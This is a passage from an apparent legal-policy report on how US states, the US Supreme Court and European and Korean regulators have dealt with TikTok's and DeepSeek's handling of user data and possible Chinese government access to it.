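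In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court extended this reasoning to the president's diplomacy. California had ordered insurers to disclose policies sold in Europe around the time of the Holocaust, while the president was negotiating voluntary settlements with European governments. The Court held that the California law had to give way, but suggested that a state acting within its traditional field should lose only if its law really conflicts with federal policy, and that the conflict should be clearer where the state's interest is stronger.

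The federal appeals court that covers Montana has turned these ideas into a two-part test. A state law fails if it has no serious claim to address a traditional state responsibility and also intrudes on the federal foreign-affairs power. Molloy found that the TikTok ban failed both parts. He also found a probable conflict like the one in *Crosby*, because the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign deals for security risks, was already negotiating with ByteDance.

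The appeals court has called the doctrine "rarely invoked". In *TikTok v. Montana*, Conley (2024) suggests it could come back into use as more states consider laws against foreign-owned platforms.

### Would a deception suit survive the test?

A deception suit starts from a much stronger legal position than Montana's ban because UDAP laws apply to every seller, and most of those laws are far older than the dispute over TikTok. States answer the preemption argument by saying that policing false statements to their own residents is a traditional state power, which they keep even when the statement concerns a foreign government. Virginia and 17 other states filed a brief supporting Montana, and Molloy agreed with them that consumer protection traditionally belongs to the states, but he did not believe that Montana's law was a consumer law.

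Paul Schwartz, a Berkeley law professor, accepts that states have a role in policing unfair trade practices. But he told Hudgins that courts may find that the 2026 Texas suits exceed the state's authority, because power over foreign relations generally belongs to the president.

His doubt is strongest when a state must prove how Chinese law works in practice. If an attorney general alleges that no company in China can refuse an intelligence demand, a state judge may have to decide whether that is true. This comes uncomfortably close to what Oregon's judges were doing in *Zschernig*. The statute's neutrality would not fully resolve the objection, because the Supreme Court looked at how Oregon's courts had applied their own statute.

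The remedy also matters, because an order to correct a false sentence in a privacy policy has little effect on foreign relations, while an order to keep data on American-owned servers looks more like trade policy. Temu accepted a term of the second kind in its settlement with Texas, so no court had to decide whether the state could have imposed it.

State measures also risk conflicting with federal policy. In Bloomberg Law's *State Security Laws Complicate Compliance Efforts* (2026), the lawyers David Kessler, Ian Richardson and Samuel Rebo cite the Texas suit against TP-Link as an example of a state acting on its own to protect national security, and warn that states do not always coordinate such measures with federal authorities.

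The closest thing to a judicial test was a suit Indiana filed in December 2022, alleging that TikTok had misled the state's consumers about the Chinese government's access to their data. TikTok moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was really about federal matters, including foreign relations. In May 2023 Judge Holly Brady of the US District Court for the Northern District of Indiana sent it back to state court (*State of Indiana v. TikTok, Inc*, 2023).

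Brady dismissed more than 90% of Indiana's 51-page complaint as "irrelevant posturing". Only two pages set out the legal claim, which she thought was simple. Whether people in China can access the data is a question of fact under an Indiana statute. What they might do with it, such as spying, could raise federal issues, but Indiana did not have to prove any of that.

She also rejected the argument that the suit interfered with CFIUS. The committee was working on how to reduce future risks, while Indiana was suing over statements TikTok had already made.

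Brady decided only which court should hear the case. TikTok could still raise preemption as a defence in state court, so her ruling does not resolve Schwartz's doubt. But it suggests that an attorney general could reduce the risk of preemption by identifying a specific false statement and proving it false, without raising espionage.

### Indiana's suit over Chinese access to data

Indiana filed an *Amended Complaint* (2023) three weeks after Brady's ruling. It still argued at length that ByteDance is subject to Chinese laws that "mandate secret cooperation" with intelligence work. The specific allegations are more useful, and Mathias (2024), in *State of Indiana v. TikTok Inc*, the appeal ruling, sets them out:

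- TikTok's chief executive and other representatives publicly denied that the Chinese government could get at users' data.
- The privacy policy told users that TikTok might share data with its parent company or affiliates, but did not mention China.
- ByteDance employees had already looked at journalists' location data.
- The browser inside the app ignores the privacy settings users have chosen in their normal browser, and TikTok does not tell them so.

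The allegation about journalists concerns something ByteDance's staff did, so it is stronger evidence of access than any reading of Chinese law. The browser claim has nothing to do with China, and a state could bring the same claim against an American app.

Indiana asked the court to impose civil penalties and make TikTok rewrite its privacy disclosures. In *Litigators of the Week* (2023), an interview about this suit and a companion case on minors, TikTok's lawyers said that losing would have forced the company to change its practices nationwide or even worldwide. One state's consumer law can therefore have effects well beyond the state, although the same is true when the defendant is American.

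The trial judge, Jennifer DeGroote, dismissed both cases in November 2023. According to CBS News, she found that her court had no jurisdiction over TikTok and that downloading a free app was not a consumer transaction under Indiana law.

The Indiana Court of Appeals reversed her in September 2024. On jurisdiction, Judge Paul Mathias cited TikTok's millions of users in Indiana and the $46 million in income it attributed to the state for 2021. TikTok argued that it had not aimed its statements at Indiana in particular, but Mathias answered that its contacts with the state were substantial and continuous. He also rejected TikTok's argument that it was unreasonable to make the company defend itself there because no state had a greater interest in the matter than any other. Accepting that argument, he reasoned, would require states to give up jurisdiction over the largest companies with the greatest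 reach.

On the second point, he held that TikTok sells users access in exchange for their personal data, even though no money changes hands. By the same reasoning, Indiana's consumer law would also cover a free chatbot that collects its users' data.

Indiana won only in part. ByteDance Ltd., the Beijing parent, and two related companies stayed out of the case because the state's arguments about contacts with Indiana concerned only TikTok Inc., the Californian company. Their absence could make the central allegation harder to prove, since many of the records showing who in China opened which data probably belong to ByteDance. Mathias also noted that Congress could displace state law on apps but had not done so, though he was discussing ordinary federal regulation rather than foreign affairs.

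On 24 June 2025, the Indiana Supreme Court left Mathias's decision in place in *State of Indiana v. TikTok, Inc* (2025), though two justices voted to take the case. WBOI's *Indiana Supreme Court allows state's lawsuits against TikTok to move forward* (2025) reported that the order came a few hours after the justices heard argument. Both suits could go ahead in the trial court. Mathias had stressed that he was judging only whether the allegations were legally sufficient, so the state still had to prove them.

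The change of ownership that ended Montana's case does not end Indiana's, because a new owner can change future access to the data but not whether earlier statements were false.

### Suits over harm to minors

Indiana's companion suit accuses TikTok of misleading parents and children about what the app contains. TikTok told the app stores that drug references, sexual content and profanity were "infrequent/mild", which helped it earn a rating for ages 12 and up. The state says such material is abundant. It also alleges that Restricted Mode, a setting meant to limit mature content, makes no meaningful difference to what a 13-year-old sees. An investigator can check this without knowing anything about Chinese law or who owns the company, by opening an account as a 13-year-old and scrolling with the setting on and then off.

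Other states have brought similar suits, which have held up well so far. Minnesota sued in August 2025 over design features that it says exploit young people's developing brains, and over virtual currencies that TikTok paired with its livestreams without a licence. The suit survived a motion to dismiss in March 2026, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison defeats motion to dismiss in lawsuit against TikTok* (2026). The Nevada Supreme Court rejected TikTok's petition against a similar case in November 2025, clearing the way for trial, according to the Nevada Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ford Prevails Against TikTok at Nevada Supreme Court* (2025). A month later, over the chief justice's dissent, a Texas appeals court refused to pause a case under the state's child online safety law, as Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Denied Pause During Appeal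 in Texas Child Safety Case* (2025) reported.

The attorneys general of Minnesota and Nevada are Democrats and those of Texas and Indiana are Republicans, so the suits are harder to dismiss as one party's campaign against China. However, these victories are all procedural, and none establishes that TikTok harmed anyone.

In August 2024 the Justice Department, after a referral from the Federal Trade Commission, sued TikTok and ByteDance in a federal court in California over children's privacy. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires websites and apps to get a parent's consent before they collect personal data from a child under 13. The government alleged that TikTok knowingly let younger children open ordinary accounts, collected their data without that consent and often failed to delete it when parents asked. It also accused the company of breaching a 2019 court order against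 Musical.ly, the app that became TikTok. The act applies equally to American companies, and the limits on state power do not affect this case because it is federal.

### What the Supreme Court accepted in *TikTok v. Garland*

TikTok and a group of users argued that a 2024 law violated their freedom of speech by barring the app from the American market unless a sale ended Chinese control. On 17 January 2025, two days before the law took effect, the US Supreme Court upheld it without dissent in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*. President Trump then postponed enforcement.

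The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. It used intermediate scrutiny, as Molloy had, because the law targeted a foreign adversary's control of the app rather than what people said on it. The lower court had upheld the law even under strict scrutiny, the most demanding test. Justice Neil Gorsuch doubted that the law was neutral about content but thought the government's interest was strong enough anyway.

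The government's interest was in stopping China from collecting the personal data of 170 million American users. TikTok did not seriously dispute how much data it collected, but argued that China was unlikely to demand it because China had better ways to get such information. The Court replied that Congress is entitled to deference when it predicts a threat. The government needed only a reasonable inference based on substantial evidence, even if China had not yet used ByteDance to get Americans' data.

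The government had also filed classified evidence, which the justices did not consider. The public record included a House committee report on Chinese law, the government's account of its failed negotiations, and a draft security agreement that listed the data TikTok collects, including users' keystroke patterns. According to the government's account, ByteDance had refused to stop sending Americans' data to China to train its recommendation algorithm. This evidence concerned the company's conduct and was much firmer than Montana's news articles.

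The government's other justification was that China could secretly manipulate what Americans saw on the app. The Court did not rule on whether that would have been enough to uphold the law. It found that Congress would have passed the law because of the data concerns alone, citing votes of 352 to 65 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate.

### Why the ruling does not settle what states may do

A year before the Supreme Court ruled, Chan (2024) argued that TikTok's victory in Montana was a bad sign for any challenge to a federal ban. If Montana lost because foreign affairs belong to the federal government, Chan reasoned, Congress would be in a much stronger position. The justices did give great weight to the federal government's judgment on national security, and a state has no similar claim to deference. They did not consider preemption or the limits on state interference with commerce,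 since neither restricts Congress.

*Garland* weakens part of Molloy's reasoning. He faulted Montana for singling out TikTok when other companies collect similar data, but the Supreme Court held that Congress could address TikTok before other companies. He also called the state's ban too broad, but the Court accepted a ban that a sale would lift, and Montana's had a similar clause. Another state that copied Montana would have a better answer on those points, but it would still have to overcome his rulings that foreign policy is not a state interest, that federal law preempts the ban, and that the ban discriminates against foreign commerce.

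The federal law may have weakened the states' position, because it lets the president decide whether a sale has ended Chinese control. A state that demanded a more complete break with ByteDance would be in much the same position as Massachusetts in *Crosby*, imposing its own sanctions alongside a federal scheme. A state penalty for false statements carries much less risk of preemption, because it does not regulate ownership.

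*Garland* does not prove a deception claim either, because the Court accepted only that China might obtain the data. TikTok's sworn statement in Montana, that it had never received a Chinese government request for American users' data, could be true even if Beijing had the power to make one. A public assurance that the Chinese government could not get the data would be much easier to attack, so a deception claim depends heavily on the company's exact words.

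## TikTok's transfers of European data to China

In Europe, TikTok had to show that its users' data was safe from the Chinese authorities. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is TikTok's lead supervisor in the EU because the company's European headquarters are in Dublin. The commission opened an inquiry in September 2021 and announced a fine of €530 million on 2 May 2025. It did not find that the Chinese government had obtained any European's data, and the GDPR did not require such a finding.

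### The transfer test

The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data out of the European Economic Area, which is the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. TikTok told the Irish regulator that it kept European users' data on servers in Singapore, the United States and Malaysia. But staff in China could access the data remotely, and TikTok did not dispute that this access counted as a transfer to China.

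According to the Data Protection Commission's decision *In the matter of TikTok Technology Limited* (2025), 26 ByteDance group companies in China had access to European data until October 2022, and 16 had access after that. Permission could last up to a year, and staff with a business need could see some data unencrypted. According to Simmons & Simmons' *International data transfers*, they used this access for content moderation, security, research, payments and customer support, among other things.

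A transfer is easiest to justify when the European Commission has made an adequacy decision, a finding that the destination's law protects personal data well enough. A company covered by one does not have to assess that law itself. In its press release on the TikTok case, the Data Protection Commission (2025) listed fifteen countries and territories with such decisions, including the United States, Japan and South Korea but not China.

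Without an adequacy decision, most companies use standard contractual clauses, a model contract in which the recipient promises to protect the data. A contract binds only the parties to it, so it cannot stop a government from demanding the data. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this problem in 2020, in a case known as *Schrems II* after the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems. Under that ruling, a company that relies on the clauses must:

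1. examine the law and practice of the destination country as they apply to the particular transfer;
2. work out whether they would defeat the promises in the contract;
3. if so, add safeguards that bring protection up to a level "essentially equivalent" to the EU's;
4. stop the transfer if it cannot guarantee that level. If the company carries on anyway, the regulator has to stop it.

The GDPR also has exceptions, for example where users consent. TikTok reserved the right to rely on them, but the regulator considered them unsuitable for transfers that were "systematic, repetitive and continuous".

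No authority approves these transfers in advance. The company does its own assessment, which a regulator may check years later. The test depends on where the data goes, not on who owns the company, so an American retailer with engineers in Shenzhen would also have to pass it. TikTok warned that the decision would have far-reaching implications for other companies, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok fined €530m by Irish data protection watchdog* (2025).

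### Where TikTok's assessment fell short

Much of the case against TikTok came from its own assessments, which covered China's Anti-Terrorism Law, Counter-Espionage Law, Cybersecurity Law and National Intelligence Law. In them, TikTok conceded that Chinese law did not match European protection. The Chinese authorities tend not to publish the criteria by which they approve demands for data. No judge or other independent body has to authorise surveillance beforehand, and people may never learn that the authorities have their data. TikTok also acknowledged that the duty to assist intelligence work is too vague for anyone to tell whether every demand would be proportionate.

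TikTok argued that none of this affected its European users because of the territoriality principle, under which a country's laws generally apply only within its borders. In its view, Chinese authorities can compel a company to hand over data stored in China, but must seek help through diplomatic or judicial channels to get data stored in Singapore, so its staff in China could lawfully refuse a demand for that data. A company that stores its users' data in China, as DeepSeek does, could not use this argument.

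The regulator answered that the data does not stay in Singapore when an employee in Beijing opens it, because the employee's computer processes it in China, even if only briefly. TikTok cited no Chinese legal authority on that situation and had not considered whether the duty to assist intelligence work could extend to its employees and their devices. Because it dismissed the gaps in Chinese law as irrelevant, it described them only in general terms and did not assess the risk to the data its staff opened.

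The regulator concluded that TikTok had failed to prove its case. It did not rule on whether Chinese law applies to the data, a question that divides specialists.

The burden on the company is heavy, though. TikTok cited the experience of its own Chinese companies, the law firm Clifford Chance and Ke Xu, an expert on Chinese law. None of them knew of a case in which the Chinese authorities had compelled anyone to disclose data stored abroad. This evidence has some weight, but less than it would in a country where the authorities could not order a company to keep a demand secret.

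It may be impossible for any company to meet the test while its staff in China read European data unencrypted. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, advised in 2021 that it knew of no technical measure that would protect data accessed this way from a country with excessive surveillance powers. In practice the rule nearly bans such access from China, although a company can comply by moving the work elsewhere.

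### The fine and the orders

The Data Protection Commission's (2025) summary of its decision divides the fine into €485 million for unlawful transfers and €45 million for poor transparency. TikTok's October 2021 privacy policy did not name China as a destination or explain that staff there could read data stored in other countries. A new policy in December 2022 did both, and the regulator accepted it. TikTok therefore ended the transparency infringement by changing its policy's wording, while staff in China continued to access the data.

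The GDPR's cap on fines depends on worldwide turnover, and the regulator included ByteDance Ltd.'s turnover when calculating it. TikTok had described ByteDance as a Cayman Islands holding company that played no part in running the app. The regulator included it because ByteDance wholly owns TikTok's Irish company through a chain of subsidiaries and TikTok had no evidence that the Irish company acted independently. The regulator found that TikTok had been negligent, and noted that it would probably have imposed a considerably larger fine for a deliberate breach.

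The regulator also ordered TikTok to suspend the transfers and to stop processing European data already in China, both within six months of the end of the period for appeals. It preferred a suspension to a permanent ban because TikTok could then resume the transfers if it found safeguards that worked. Unlike the American law of 2024, the orders did not require ByteDance to sell anything.

Other European authorities could have objected to the draft decision, but none did. France's authority wanted a slightly larger fine of €550 million, the top of the proposed range.

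### European data on servers in China

TikTok's legal argument depended on the data being outside China. For more than three years it told the inquiry that it stored no European users' data there, which turned out to be wrong. The dates in early 2025 show how little the regulator knew:

- 19 February: TikTok's Irish company learns of a problem that has left some European data on servers in China.
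- 21 February: The regulator, unaware of this, sends its draft decision to the other European authorities.
- 21 March: The four weeks for objections end. On the same day TikTok tells the regulator that it will have to correct earlier statements, but gives no details. It also moves the data to Singapore.
- 26 March: TikTok deletes the data in China.
- 9 April: TikTok tells the regulator what happened.
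- 30 April: The regulator adopts its decision, which covers remote access only.

The data had already been gone from China for two weeks when the regulator learned that it had been stored there. TikTok said the cases were limited and that it had investigated promptly. The regulator expressed "deep concern" that TikTok's inaccurate information had kept it from investigating all of the transfers. The €530 million fine does not cover the storage or the false statements about it.

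On 4 July 2025 the regulator opened a second inquiry, into whether the storage was lawful. TikTok may find it harder to defend itself in this inquiry, because it had concluded in its own assessments that Chinese law did not give equivalent protection to data stored in China.

Although the Data Protection Commission (DPC) can fine TikTok hundreds of millions of euros, it had relied on the company to say where its servers were. TikTok also corrected the error itself, and the DPC might never have found it otherwise. In the second inquiry, the DPC inspected TikTok's offices, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*. But because the data has been deleted, investigators will probably still have to reconstruct what happened from TikTok's records.

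### Project Clover

TikTok's practical answer to the regulator is Project Clover, a programme to build what it calls a secure enclave for European users' data. Clover blocks staff in China from accessing some categories of data. For the rest, it encrypts or removes the main identifiers so that engineers can work on a record without seeing whose it is. TikTok also submitted a report by Prateek Mittal, a computer engineer at Princeton, on Clover's use of differential privacy, a technique that adds statistical noise to data so that results reveal little about any one person.

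The regulator agreed that Clover had greatly reduced the categories of data that staff in China could access, but they could still see users' videos, comments, general location and direct messages, and a time-stamped record of each person's activity on the app. Removing the account name may not hide who wrote a message if the text identifies the writer. The regulator also thought Clover had not solved the legal problem, because computers in China were still processing the data.

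TikTok hired NCC Group, a British security company, to audit Project Clover's controls and monitor the flow of data. An outside monitor can check who opens a record and whether the access rules work, but it can't know what the Chinese authorities might demand of an employee who has read the record. TikTok also chose NCC and pays it, just as Temu chooses and pays the auditors under its settlement with Texas.

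In its letters of spring 2025, TikTok corrected both its account of where it stored data and what it had told the inquiry about how Clover operated. For a time, therefore, the regulator had been assessing the safeguard from an inaccurate description.

### The appeal

TikTok appealed on eleven grounds. It denied any breach and said the procedure was unfair, in part because the DPC had failed to engage with its material on Clover, according to Echo Live's *TikTok challenge to DPC privacy breach finding opens before High Court*.

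The appeal automatically put payment of the fine on hold. TikTok had to ask the High Court separately to pause the two orders, and Judge Rory Mulcahy did so in November 2025 in *TikTok Technology Limited v Data Protection Commission* (2025). Matheson's *Raising the bar* reports TikTok's argument that the order to suspend transfers could cost it more than €1 billion that it could never recover and force thousands of employees to relocate. Mulcahy found the evidence of loss "robust", but Irish Legal News' *Stay on DPC decision granted to TikTok* quotes him as calling the possibility of harm to users' rights "far from certain". The regulator had ruled against TikTok without evidence that China had taken anyone's data, and the lack of such evidence helped TikTok to continue the transfers.

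The regulator appealed against the stay to the Supreme Court. The court set out a new test that starts with a strong presumption in favour of a regulator's decision, which should make such stays harder to get in future. But it left this stay in place on 30 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Supreme Court dismissed Data Protection Commission appeal*.

Mulcahy ruled on the appeal itself on 3 June 2026, in *Tiktok Technology Limited and Anor -v- Data Protection Commission* (2026), and upheld both findings of infringement. Arthur Cox's *The TikTok decision* (2026) explains his reasoning. TikTok had argued that a company need only satisfy itself that the data is adequately protected. Mulcahy thought this unworkable. He held that a company must be able to demonstrate the protection, and that a regulator may check whether the company's assessment is good enough. The regulator can find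 an infringement because of a gap in that assessment, without studying the foreign law independently.

This is a considerable victory for European regulators, few of which could investigate Chinese surveillance law in depth. But a finding against a company on this basis establishes very little about what the Chinese authorities can or would do.

Mulcahy cancelled the orders and sent the matter back to the regulator. He found that it had wrongly refused to consider Xu's third opinion on Chinese law, which TikTok had submitted in March 2025. It had also failed to explain why it concluded that Clover's privacy measures made no difference to the orders. These errors did not affect the infringement findings, which concern transfers up to May 2023, but they did affect the orders, because an order to stop future transfers depends on the safeguards now in place.

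The ruling exposes a weakness in the regulator's technical skill, or at least in how it explained its technical judgment. If the regulator wants to suspend the transfers again, it will have to show in detail why data with the identifiers removed is still at risk in China.

Newman (2026) reported in *Irish court upholds TikTok GDPR findings, orders review of data transfer measures* that TikTok could meanwhile continue sending European data to China. At the end of June, the regulator planned to decide "in the coming period" whether to seek new sanctions, according to The News International's *TikTok liability upheld while data transfer ban faces regulatory review* (2026). No order had taken effect almost five years after the regulator opened its inquiry.

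Mulcahy confirmed that the regulator was entitled to fine TikTok, but dealt with the fines separately in a judgment of 30 June, *TikTok Technology Limited and Anor -v- Data Protection Commissioner* (2026). Irish privacy fines are slow to reach the state because a court has to confirm them before they become payable. By September 2026 the regulator had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines on all companies and collected barely €20 million, less than half of one per cent, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). TikTok's Irish company has increased its legal provisions to more than €900 million, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok’s Irish arm cuts headcount by 600 as legal provisions rise* (2026), though that sum may cover other cases too.

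### Meta's fine for transfers to the United States

In May 2023, two years before the TikTok decision, the same regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion under the same article of the GDPR. Meta had been sending European Facebook users' data to the United States, also under standard contractual clauses. The problem was American surveillance law, especially section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets intelligence agencies obtain foreigners' communications from American companies. In *Schrems II* the Court of Justice had already found that this law went too far and that Europeans had no effective way to challenge it in court. The regulator gave Meta five months to suspend the transfers.

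The Meta case is strong evidence that the rule is not aimed at China. The Irish regulator applied it to an American company first, and fined Meta more than twice as much as TikTok. The regulator had not wanted to fine Meta, and did so only after other European authorities objected to its draft decision and the European Data Protection Board overruled it.

In the Meta case, the regulator could rely on a court's judgment that American law was inadequate. No court had made such a judgment about Chinese law, so the TikTok decision depended on what TikTok had conceded and what it had failed to prove.

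Meta never had to stop its transfers. In October 2022 President Biden had signed an executive order that limited American surveillance to what was necessary and proportionate, and set up a review court to hear complaints from Europeans. On 10 July 2023, before Meta's deadline, the European Commission accepted these changes and adopted an adequacy decision for American companies that join the new EU-US Data Privacy Framework. Meta joined, which gave it a lawful basis for future transfers. The framework did not cancel the fine for past transfers, and Meta appealed that fine.

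The arrangement may not last. The Court of Justice struck down two earlier ones, in 2015 and 2020, and a later president could withdraw the executive order this one depends on. In September 2025, the EU's General Court rejected a challenge by the French politician Philippe Latombe, who appealed.

TikTok has no comparable legal basis for sending European data to China, because only governments can create one. China would have to limit its intelligence agencies' access to the data and give Europeans an independent body to complain to, and the European Commission would have to accept that these changes worked in practice. The United States made similar concessions to keep data flowing to its companies. The same transfer rule applies to Meta and TikTok, but a company's chances of avoiding its consequences depend partly on what its government is willing to negotiate.

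TikTok can still try to persuade the regulator that Clover protects the data well enough, or it can give the work to staff outside China.

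## Privacy orders against DeepSeek in Italy, South Korea and Germany

DeepSeek had no office in Europe when millions of people downloaded its chatbot in January 2025, whereas TikTok has an Irish company that a regulator can question and fine. Two Chinese companies run DeepSeek's service, and AGCM (2025), the Italian competition and consumer authority, found that they have no premises outside China. Italy's privacy regulator still ordered them to stop handling Italians' data. South Korea's regulator persuaded them to change the app, and Berlin's regulator asked Apple and Google to take it down.

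The GDPR covers a company outside the EU if it offers goods or services, even free ones, to people in the EU. The company must show some intention of serving them, and regulators look for signs such as a local language or currency. A website that people in the EU can open is not enough by itself. A company covered this way must also appoint a representative in the EU. Romano explains in *Data Sovereignty and AI Regulation* that the representative deals with regulators and users on the company's behalf and keeps records of the company's data processing.

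TikTok answers mainly to Ireland's regulator, but DeepSeek had no EU office, so each national authority could investigate it separately, and several soon did. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) lists investigations in twelve European countries besides Italy, although for Belgium and Portugal it describes only complaints by consumer groups. Ireland's regulator sent DeepSeek questions on 29 January 2025, and a year later no follow-up had become public.

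### Italy's order

In late January 2025 the consumer organisation Altroconsumo complained about DeepSeek to the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, according to D'Ottavio's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*. Euroconsumers (2025), the group to which Altroconsumo belongs, objected that DeepSeek's privacy policy gave only generic purposes for using people's data, such as "analytics" and "security", and that DeepSeek had published no assessment of the risks of sending the data to China.

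The Garante wrote to DeepSeek on 28 January, citing a possible high risk to the data of millions of people in Italy (Garante's *IA*, 2025). It asked what personal data the companies collected, from where, for what purpose and on what legal basis, and whether they kept it on servers in China. According to Fortune's *Italy briefly blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns* (2025), the Garante also asked what information they had used to train the model and, if they had scraped data from the web, how they had informed users. The companies had 20 days to reply.

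The companies replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed the DeepSeek app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them. The Garante called this reply "entirely unsatisfactory" in its press release *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), and on 30 January it ordered the companies to stop processing the data of people in Italy.

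The order itself, Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), is short. Officials had checked that the app was gone from the Apple and Google stores. But the website still worked, and people who had already registered could log in. The Garante concluded that DeepSeek "unquestionably" offered its service to people in Italy, so the GDPR applied. It then found that DeepSeek had:

- failed to cooperate, because its reply did not explain how it handled personal data;
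- published a privacy policy only in English, without all the information that the GDPR requires;
- not stated its legal basis for each use of the data;
- made it hard for people to exercise their rights, since they could not tell what the company did with their data;
- stored the data in China, in breach of the duty to keep it secure;
- appointed no representative in the EU.

The Garante was probably right that the GDPR applied, since DeepSeek had offered the app in the Italian app stores until that week and was still serving people who had signed up. But the Garante gave little reasoning for this finding and did not discuss whether DeepSeek had meant to serve Italians. AGCM later recorded that DeepSeek ran no advertising campaigns in Italy. The English-only privacy policy breaks the rules on notices, but it also gives DeepSeek an argument that it was not aiming at Italians.

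Most of the other breaches are omissions that a regulator can establish by reading a web page and a letter, and they would be breaches for a company from any country. The finding about China is the weakest. The Garante treated storage there as a security failure without saying which protection was missing, and it did not examine Chinese law. Romano notes that it also took no position on the rules for data transfers. The order also shows signs of haste. It dates DeepSeek's privacy policy to 5 December 2025, ten months after the order was issued, presumably a mistake for 2024.

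### What the Italian order changed

The Garante called its measure a "definitive limitation", although it reserved the right to take further steps after completing its investigation. Violating the order can lead to criminal penalties and a fine. But the Garante addressed the order only to the two companies in China and did not tell Italian internet providers to block the website, so it relied on DeepSeek to comply.

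DeepSeek seems to have complied only partly with the Italian privacy order. On 10 December 2025, AGCM officials typed "Ciao, come stai?" into the chatbot and recorded a reply in Italian, so the service was apparently still available in Italy more than ten months after the order. In the consumer case that prompted this check, DeepSeek also promised to show Italian terms of use to visitors with Italian internet addresses, which makes little sense unless it expected to keep serving them.

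The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (March 2026) describes DeepSeek as "effectively excluded from the Italian market", which is more accurate for the app stores than for the website. But the app's withdrawal came before the order, so the Garante's questions probably did more to cause it than the ban did.

The Garante has announced no final decision. Its summary of the year's work, *Relazione sull'attività 2025*, published on 2 July 2026, begins its account of 2025 with the order against DeepSeek but mentions no fine and no outcome of the investigation. DeepSeek appointed an EU representative in late May 2025, according to Christakis and Raj, fixing one of the breaches nearly four months after the Garante had identified it.

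### The ChatGPT precedent

The Garante had used the same power against an American company two years earlier. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 without a European office. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, and ten days later the Garante issued an emergency order against the processing of Italians' data. It cited the breach, no clear legal basis, poor transparency and a lack of age checks.

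OpenAI suspended ChatGPT in Italy and negotiated. On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend its ban in return for a list of changes. Within weeks OpenAI had added a privacy notice, a way for people to keep their data out of training and an age verification system, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum article. ChatGPT then returned to Italy. The ban worked because OpenAI wanted its Italian users back and was willing to change the product.

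In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month awareness campaign in the Italian media. A court in Rome annulled both on 18 March 2026, solely on grounds of jurisdiction, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). On 15 February 2024 the Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's new Dublin subsidiary as its European establishment, which made Ireland the lead authority. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended by then, but the court held that any case without a final decision had to move to Dublin. Other European authorities had already sent their files there.

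The court never ruled on whether OpenAI had broken the law, because the judge needed to decide only the first of the company's ten grounds of appeal. OpenAI also argued that it fell outside the GDPR's territorial scope, but it did so in court, after changing its product.

The ruling could affect DeepSeek because the Italian investigation is still open. If DeepSeek set up a genuine main office in Dublin, it could argue that the rest of the case should go to the Irish regulator. Appointing a representative does not have this effect, because a representative is not an office of the company.

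The precedent also helps the Garante's credibility, because it blocked an American chatbot before it blocked DeepSeek, and for several of the same failings. In July 2026 it fined the American company behind Character.AI €158,000, partly for appointing an EU representative late, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. It had also temporarily blocked Clothoff, an app run from the British Virgin Islands that makes fake nude images of real people.

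The Garante's order against DeepSeek was harsher in form than its order against OpenAI, which was temporary from the start. A plausible reason is that DeepSeek denied that European law applied to it. But sceptics can find another explanation in an interview that D'Ottavio quotes, in which a member of the Garante's board called the block "an emblematic case" of cultural differences, with data protection "subordinated to state control in China".

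### South Korea's inquiry

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission also began by questioning DeepSeek, but the company responded differently. In February 2025 it appointed an agent in South Korea and admitted that it had not taken full account of Korean privacy law when it launched. On 15 February DeepSeek suspended new downloads on the commission's advice. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open.

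The commission's technical checks then found that DeepSeek had been sending data to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance. The data included the text users typed into the chatbot and information about their devices and networks. DeepSeek had not told users about this or asked for their consent. It said it used Volcano Engine's services to improve security and the app's interface, and it stopped sending the typed text on 10 April.

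The Korean finding is the strongest in the three countries because it concerns something DeepSeek had done without telling anyone, whereas the Italian and German regulators relied mostly on what DeepSeek had published about itself. The finding does not show that the Chinese government or ByteDance read anyone's conversations. The breach does not depend on ByteDance's nationality, since the commission also objected to undisclosed transfers to companies in the United States.

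In late April the commission recommended that DeepSeek delete the text it had sent to Volcano Engine, establish a legal basis for sending data abroad and publish a privacy policy in Korean. A company that accepts such a recommendation must carry it out as if it were an order and report what it has done. The app returned to the Korean stores on 28 April, about ten weeks after leaving them.

The deletion is hard to verify. The commission can watch what an app sends from a phone in Seoul, but it can't see whether a company in Beijing has erased its copies, so it has to rely on DeepSeek's account, much as the Irish regulator had to rely on TikTok's.

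### Why DeepSeek cooperated in South Korea

Christakis and Raj attribute the different responses to the regulators' leverage, each system's means of holding a foreign company to account, and the commercial value of the market. The Korean commission had a reputation for tough enforcement. It had fined Google and Meta a combined 100 billion won or so in 2022, so DeepSeek had reason to take it seriously. The commission also had a local agent to deal with from the start.

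The regulators' approaches may also have mattered. The Korean commission offered DeepSeek a way back into the app stores, while the Garante banned it two days after first questioning it. But DeepSeek had just told the Garante that European law did not apply, which left little to negotiate. By the time DeepSeek had to deal with the Korean commission, it had also seen that answer lead to a ban in Italy.

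DeepSeek could neglect Europe and still grow. Christakis and Raj report that its downloads grew by 960% worldwide in the nine months after it released its R1 model. They cite Microsoft research that put its market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus and between 11% and 18% in parts of Africa. Its share in the West stayed low, which they attribute to regulatory friction, though Western users also had ChatGPT and other established chatbots to choose from. DeepSeek's behaviour could be read uncharitably as forum-shopping, but they also offer a kinder reading, that a small company under pressure from many governments dealt first with those that mattered most to it.

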